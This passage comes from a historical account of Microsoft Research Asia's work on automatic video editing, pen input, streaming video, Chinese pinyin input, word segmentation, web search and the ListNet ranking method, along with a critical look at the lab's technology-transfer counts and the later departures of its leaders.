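Mercer told Microsoft that Movie Maker used to lose product reviews to its competitors and was now winning them, partly because of AutoMovie, and called the new version "radical innovation". Others were already working on automatic editing. In November 2001, *muvee autoProducer Showcased at COMDEX* (Sheckter, 2001) described a rival program for camcorder owners with no patience for editing. The program looked for poor footage, faces and camera movement, analysed the beat and tempo of the music, and decided where to cut. In 2002, Foote, Cooper and Girgensohn published a paper at ACM Multimedia on making music videos automatically.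 Microsoft's advantage was that it could put the feature into software for Windows XP, where far more people would come across it.

The group kept working on automatic editing. One system turned a series of photographs into a video. Another, described by Hua, Lu and Zhang in *Automatic Music Video Generation Based on Temporal Pattern Analysis*, searched a song for repeated passages and used them to structure the pictures, as professional music videos do. But AutoMovie had not made editing easy for everyone. In *LazyCut* (2005), Hua and Li still called video authoring "a tedious and extremely time consuming task" and proposed a new system based on templates.

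### Ink and streaming video

The Tablet PC, a portable computer with a pen, came out in 2002. Its designers in Redmond wanted people to be able to write or draw anywhere on the screen. The computer therefore had to work out which marks were words and send only those to the handwriting recognition program, which would return nonsense if given a drawing such as a smiley face.

Jian Wang's user interface team in Beijing worked on this problem. A single pen stroke reveals very little, since a circle may be a letter, a wheel or a ring around a word. The team's software therefore evaluated possible groupings of strokes. Even if only consecutive strokes can form a group, 21 strokes can be divided in more than a million ways. The team also helped the computer follow lines of writing that sloped down the page or ran in a circle. Terri Chudzik, the lead program manager for the Tablet PC, called the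 lab's contribution "vital". Microsoft gave no error rate, so Chudzik's comment is the only evidence of how well the software worked.

The work on streaming video came from Ya-Qin Zhang's own field. Shipeng Li, who had worked in his laboratory at Sarnoff, followed him to Beijing within months. At the time, a company that wanted to send a film to people with fast and slow connections normally had to prepare a separate version for each speed. Scalable coding lets it prepare a single version, with a small base layer that gives a rough picture and further data that sharpen it. The server sends everyone the base layer and as much of the rest as each connection can carry, and it can adjust the amount when a wireless signal weakens.

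Video compression saves space by storing most frames as changes from an earlier frame. If the changes refer to the sharp version of that frame, errors build up for viewers on slow connections, who don't have that version. Using only the rough version avoids these errors but makes the changes larger, so everyone needs more data for the same quality. Engineers have to compromise between the two. In 2004 Wu and colleagues published a complete streaming system of this type, called SMART.

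### From the lab to the product groups

The lab kept its own team of developers to work with Microsoft's product teams, most of which were across the Pacific in Redmond. These developers met the product teams to find out what they needed, looked for research that might help, and built prototypes with the researchers. They also helped when a deadline was close. Microsoft's other research labs later set up similar teams.

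The researchers spent so many hours on email and video conferences with Redmond that both sides laughed when they tried to add them up. Mercer was impressed that the lab's technology often arrived nearly ready for use, and that the researchers would trade some of its power for speed or simplicity. Hongjiang Zhang thought a researcher had to anticipate what a product team would want in its next version and then fight for the idea like a parent, saying "I want my baby born."

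On November 3, 2003, Microsoft announced the Advanced Technology Center, a larger version of the same arrangement, and planned to staff it with 80 engineers and developers within a year. They would finish what the researchers had started and develop products for Asian users. Ya-Qin Zhang said this would free the researchers to concentrate on hard problems.

A year later the center had a staff of about 100, a quarter more than planned, and Hongjiang Zhang still meant to double it by mid-2005. It had projects for nearly all of Microsoft's business divisions, including advertising technology for MSN, the company's web portal. Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft Research, gave another reason for its growth when he told Buderi and Huang that Redmond could not do some things because "they're just not capable of staffing" them. The center therefore supplied engineers to the whole company as well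 as helping to turn the lab's inventions into products.

### Counting the transfers

The lab counted the technologies it had passed to product groups, much as it counted papers.

| Date | Total | Added since the previous count | Average per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | 72 | 72 in five years | 1.2 | Microsoft |
| November 2004 | close to 100 | up to 28 in 12 months | up to 2.3 | Shum, in Buderi and Huang |
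| January 2006 | about 120 | about 20 in 14 months | about 1.4 | Shum, in Taft |

In 2004 Shum told the advisers that the lab had transferred more technologies than any other Microsoft research lab outside Redmond, and Buderi and Huang add that the figure "was growing fast". It had grown fast in the center's first year, but then seems to have slowed just when Hongjiang Zhang planned to double the number of engineers. The last two totals are round numbers, so the slowdown may not be real. If the true figures were 95 and 125, the monthly rate rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.1. Even so, the totals show no jump of the kind one might expect from twice as many engineers. Shum did tell Taft that more than 40 other technologies were ready to follow, and the center may have been busy with larger jobs that each counted only once.

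The main weakness of the lab's count is that it gives every technology equal weight. AutoMovie, which helped to sell a product, counts as one technology, and so does a small improvement deep inside Windows. Microsoft admitted in 2003 that most computer users might never recognise many of the 72 technologies. The lab also decided what to include, and published neither a full list nor a definition. It could presumably have counted its work for Movie Maker as one transfer or as two, since the method for splitting video into shots came before AutoMovie. The total for January 2006 included technology in Windows Vista, which Microsoft had not yet released. The lab gave no figure for the technologies that product teams turned down, or for those they used once and then dropped.

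## Language and web search: from typing Chinese to ranking pages

Computer users in China had to type Chinese on keyboards made for the Roman alphabet, so the lab's language research had a huge potential market. At first, though, the lab had almost no language group. When Haifeng Wang, a new PhD from the Harbin Institute of Technology, asked at his interview who was working on language, he was told that nobody was. The interviewer suggested that he work with the director, Kai-Fu Lee, and according to the journalist Wang, Lee did derive formulas with him on a whiteboard. The group came to include Jianfeng Gao and Changning Huang, a retired Tsinghua professor in his sixties whom everyone called Tom. Ming Zhou, who later led the group, joined in 1999.

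### Typing Chinese

Most people in China type in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Roman letters, and software turns the letters into characters. Ignoring tones, Mandarin has only about 406 syllables for more than 6,000 common characters, or about 15 characters per syllable on average. *Pinyin-to-Chinese Character Computer Conversion Systems and the Realization of Digraphia in China*, on Pinyin.info, gives the example of *feng*, which can be the character for wind, bee, mountain peak or mad, among others.

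A program that looks at one syllable at a time has no way to choose between them. In 2000 Chen and Lee, in *A New Statistical Approach to Chinese Pinyin Input*, described a program that converts a whole sentence at once and uses the context to decide. If *P* is the string of letters that the user typed and *H* is a possible sentence in characters, the program looks for the *H* that is most probable given *P*. By Bayes' rule, this is the *H* with the largest value of

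Pr(*H*) × Pr(*P* | *H*)

The full rule also divides by Pr(*P*), but that is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it.

The first term is the language model, which estimates how likely the sentence is in Chinese. It predicts each word from the two words before it, and the researchers trained it on 1.6 billion characters of text. The second term is the typing model, which estimates how likely someone who wanted to write *H* would be to type *P*. Earlier programs set this probability to 1 for a correct spelling and 0 for anything else, so a single typo ruled out the right sentence.

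Typing mistakes are common in pinyin because many southerners do not distinguish *sh* from *s* or *zh* from *z* in speech, and users tend not to check the letters until the characters appear. Chen and Lee therefore estimated the typing model from real mistakes. They collected about eight hours of typing from each of 100 people and kept a tenth of it for testing.

Suppose a user types *sishi* after the words for "this is". The letters are the correct spelling of 四十, "forty", but a southerner might also type them for 事实, "fact", which is properly *shishi*. The probabilities in this table are invented:

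| Candidate | Language model | Typing model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 四十, "forty" | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 事实, "fact" | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The program chooses "fact", even though this means assuming a spelling mistake, because the word fits the context much better. A program that allowed no mistakes would have written "this is forty".

Without the typing model, Chen and Lee's program got 6.82 percent of characters wrong when the pinyin was perfect and 20.84 percent wrong when it came from real users. The users had mistyped only about 4.6 percent of the characters, so each typing mistake caused about three wrong characters. The typing model reduced the errors on real input by about 30 percent, which still left roughly one character in seven wrong. Ordinary typists would therefore have seen much lower accuracy than the 95 percent given in the paper's conclusion.

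Chen and Lee also tried adjusting the program to the typist. They raised the language model's probability to a power, with lower powers making the program give more weight to the typed letters. With a power of 0.5, the program would choose "forty" in the example above. They tested three users and an imaginary perfect typist, and reported an average error of 10.16 percent with the best power for each, against 11.6 percent with the best single power for all four. However, the four individual results they printed average 11.41 percent, so the improvement was only about 0.2 points.

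A more useful addition let people mix English words into Chinese text without switching modes. This raised the total error rate only slightly, from 4.19 to 4.28 percent, although the program got 3.6 percent of the English wrong.

According to Wang, Microsoft's improved input method made fewer mistakes on whole sentences and let people type faster, and the work later influenced the Japanese version. Lee told Bill Gates that doubling the speed of Chinese input would save users a billion hours in every two hours of work. Gates replied that this was more than Microsoft could save by making computers start faster. Lee's figure assumes a billion people typing, but in 2006 Shum put the number of internet users in China at a little over 105 million. Looking back in 2016, Lee said that the lab's early work on predictive pinyin had been ahead of its time, but that the products people knew, such as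 the Chinese company Sogou's input method, were not necessarily Microsoft's.

### Finding the words

The language model works with words, but written Chinese has no spaces between them. *Chinese Word Segmentation and Named Entity Recognition* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2006) described MSRSeg, a program that finds the boundaries. MSRSeg had a dictionary of 98,668 entries, but a dictionary is not enough, because new words such as the one for SARS keep appearing, and a particle meaning "already" can split the word for "eat" in two. People also disagree about the boundaries; in an earlier study, two human judges agreed less than 80 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues decided that there was no single right answer. A search engine does better with short words, because they match more documents, while speech recognition does better with long ones. MSRSeg therefore looked for five kinds of word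 at once, including names, dates and new words, and then adjusted the boundaries to the required standard, using rules it had learned from examples. Gao and colleagues reported that it matched the best systems of the time on five test sets, each with its own standard. Four of these came from an international competition, which makes the result more convincing than the scores of 98 or 99 percent that some earlier papers had claimed on easy texts they had chosen themselves.

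### The turn to search

Microsoft was late to take web search seriously. Its portal MSN had offered a search engine since 1998, but the technology came from LookSmart and later Inktomi, which became part of Yahoo. According to Microsoft's 2005 account, the company did not ask Ken Moss, a manager at MSN, to look into building its own search engine until January 2003.

Some of the lab's work on search predated the research area it began in mid-2004. Wei-Ying Ma, who joined in 2001 and led the lab's search researchers, was already studying the subject with Wen Jirong and others. *Microsoft Research Asia at the Web Track of TREC 2003* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2003) describes the lab's entry in an annual test of search systems. So the new area seems to have given a larger place to research already under way.

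The seven SIGIR papers that Shum reported for 2004 were 12 percent of the conference's 58, about twice the lab's share of SIGGRAPH that year. Rankdblp lists two of the seven as the work of Ma, Wen and younger colleagues. Both papers divided web pages into blocks, so that a search engine could treat an article separately from the menu beside it. The conference was in July, so they must have done this research before the new area existed or just as it began. Ma writes on his home page that between 2005 and 2009 his teams consistently supplied 5 to 10 percent of the full papers on web search at SIGIR and other conferences. His figure is not directly comparable with the 12 percent, because he counted only his own teams' papers on one subject, while Shum counted the whole lab's.

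The lab also worked on the advertising that pays for search. One program automatically checked whether an advertisement matched the query it would appear beside. In January 2006 Shum told Taft that much of the technology in Ad Center, Microsoft's new advertising platform, came from Beijing, and that the lab was working on a shopping service for MSN. He said that three years earlier not even Google had worked out how to make money from search, and that Microsoft now had to fight for "at least" a third of the market.

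Shum was sure that the search engine itself would soon be good enough. He admitted that Google had been ahead of most competitors on relevance (how well the results fit the query), but said that MSN was "closing the gap like crazy" and would catch up "in a matter of months". He was more cautious about search in general. About 95 percent of queries were one or two words long, and no engine handled longer ones well. He guessed that search engines gave about 30 percent of the correct answers, yet users were happy with them while complaining about speech recognition that was 95 percent correct. He expected users to become harder to please.

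Shum did not say how he measured the gap, so it is hard to check whether MSN closed it. If it did, users still did not switch to it. Microsoft put more of the lab's people into the effort, starting with Shum, and the lab set up a Search Technology Center under Hsiao-Wuen Hon, according to Xconomy. Yet Bing, which replaced MSN's engine, was still struggling in 2013. Shum had treated relevance as the main obstacle, but people used to one search engine have little reason to move to another that is only as good.

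### Learning to order a list

A search engine scores each page for the query and lists the pages from highest score to lowest. The score combines many features, such as how well the text matches the query and how pages link to one another. In learning to rank, a program uses examples that people have already judged to learn how much each feature should count.

Most earlier methods learned from pairs of pages, trying to put the better page of each pair first. A query with many results produces far more pairs than one with few, so it has too much influence on what the program learns. Counting wrongly ordered pairs also ignores where they are in the list, although mistakes at the top matter most to the user. In *Learning to Rank*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) proposed ListNet, which learns from the whole list at once. Tie-Yan Liu and Hang Li were at the lab, and the other three authors were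 at Tsinghua and National Taiwan University.

To compare two lists, ListNet turns their scores into probabilities. Imagine drawing up a list at random, starting from the top, in such a way that pages with higher scores are more likely to come next. Every order is possible, but the one that follows the scores is the most likely. A program could compare the probabilities of all the orders, but ten pages have more than 3.6 million. Cao and colleagues proved that there is a short cut if the program considers only which page comes first. The probability that page *j* comes first is

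*P*(*j*) = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

where *s*ⱼ is the page's score and *n* is the number of pages. The program calculates these probabilities once from the correct scores and once from its own. It then measures the difference with a formula called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ *P*correct(*j*) × ln *P*model(*j*)

If three pages, A, B and C, have correct scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities of coming first are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

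| Model's scores for A, B and C | Model's probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (correct) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2, 0, 1 (last two swapped) | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.99 |
| 1, 2, 0 (first two swapped) | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 1.25 |

The loss is 0.83 even when the model is exactly right, because the correct probabilities are spread over three pages. The model's error is therefore measured by how far the loss rises above that minimum. Each of the two swaps puts one pair in the wrong order, so a method that counts misordered pairs would give them the same score, while ListNet gives a higher loss to the swap at the top.

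After each query, the program adjusts the feature weights slightly to reduce the loss. In the second row of the table, B's probability is 0.155 too low and C's is 0.155 too high, so the program shifts weight towards the features that B has and C lacks. When a query has only two pages, this method is the same as RankNet, a 2005 method that learns from pairs of pages. For longer lists, it is much faster than RankNet, since 1,000 pages can form nearly half a million pairs.

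Cao and colleagues tested ListNet on three collections. TREC had about a million web pages from American government sites and 50 queries, and OHSUMED had 348,566 medical documents and 106 queries. CSearch came from an unnamed commercial search engine and had about 25,000 queries with 1,000 pages each. The table gives the mean average precision for the first two. This measure is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

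| Method | TREC | OHSUMED |
|---|---|---|
| ListNet | 0.216 | 0.305 |
| RankNet | 0.197 | 0.303 |
| Ranking SVM | 0.193 | 0.297 |
| RankBoost | 0.174 | 0.297 |

On TREC, a small sample of 50 queries, ListNet scored about 10 percent higher than RankNet and 24 percent higher than RankBoost. On OHSUMED, its lead over RankNet almost disappeared, and Ranking SVM beat it on two of the measures that cover only the top few results. ListNet consistently beat RankNet and RankBoost on CSearch, by far the largest test. Ranking SVM could not handle that much data.

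The best evidence that ListNet ranked better because it trained on whole lists comes from the two methods' training runs on the TREC data. At first RankNet's loss, which measured how well it ordered pairs, fell and its rankings improved. After about 60 rounds the loss was still falling, but the rankings were getting worse. ListNet's loss and the quality of its rankings levelled off together. Microsoft applied for a patent on the method in October 2007 and received it in 2010 (Liu, Li and colleagues 2010, *Listwise ranking*).

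### Baidu and QQ

The lab's former leaders thought that research of this quality had done Microsoft little good in China. By 2010 Hongjiang Zhang was chief technology officer of the research and development group that Ya-Qin Zhang led. Both told Wang in 2016 that their work had come to seem remote from the people around them. "People don't use Bing, people use Baidu", Hongjiang Zhang said, and he asked whether anyone could make MSN's chat program compete with QQ, which belonged to the Chinese company Tencent. He had hardly used QQ himself. He was shaken by the success of Yang Yongzhi, a young engineer who had left Microsoft and made Dolphin, a web browser that became popular abroad. Hongjiang Zhang could not see what Yang would have achieved by staying.

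Ya-Qin Zhang thought no multinational company could have kept its place once Chinese internet companies had grown up. But he blamed Microsoft for losing the phone market. He said his successor as head of its phone software, who came from the corporate side of the business, had filled the system with office features and made it slow. Jian Wang, who had worked on Chinese input and led the Tablet PC team, left for the internet company Alibaba in 2008. He had noticed how often Gates still talked about Internet Explorer, and concluded that a software company would find it very hard to become an internet company.

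All three had gone to Chinese companies, and Ya-Qin Zhang was president of Baidu when he gave the interview, so they had an incentive to describe Microsoft's decline as inevitable. They also complained mostly about Microsoft's products and strategy, which the lab had little control over. Still, Lee had recruited people by promising that their work would reach vast numbers of users, and the men who had built the lab no longer believed it would do so in China.

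Shum, who was still at Microsoft, did not see the departures as a failure. He told Wang that the lab could not remain the only successful computing organisation in China, and that it was "very normal" for it to train people for local companies, universities and start-ups. By 2016 more than 500 of the lab's 4,800 former interns were working at large Chinese technology companies, and over 100 people from the lab were teaching at leading universities. At an annual meeting of the phone maker Xiaomi, Hongjiang Zhang asked who had come from the Advanced Technology Center, and 43 people raised their hands.

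This answer is convincing from China's point of view but less so from Microsoft's, because Microsoft had paid for the training and now had to compete with the companies that benefited from it. Shum did not want to stop people from founding companies, but he said that if the lab was no longer the best place for those who wanted to do research that affected products and society, "we need to do some soul-searching".
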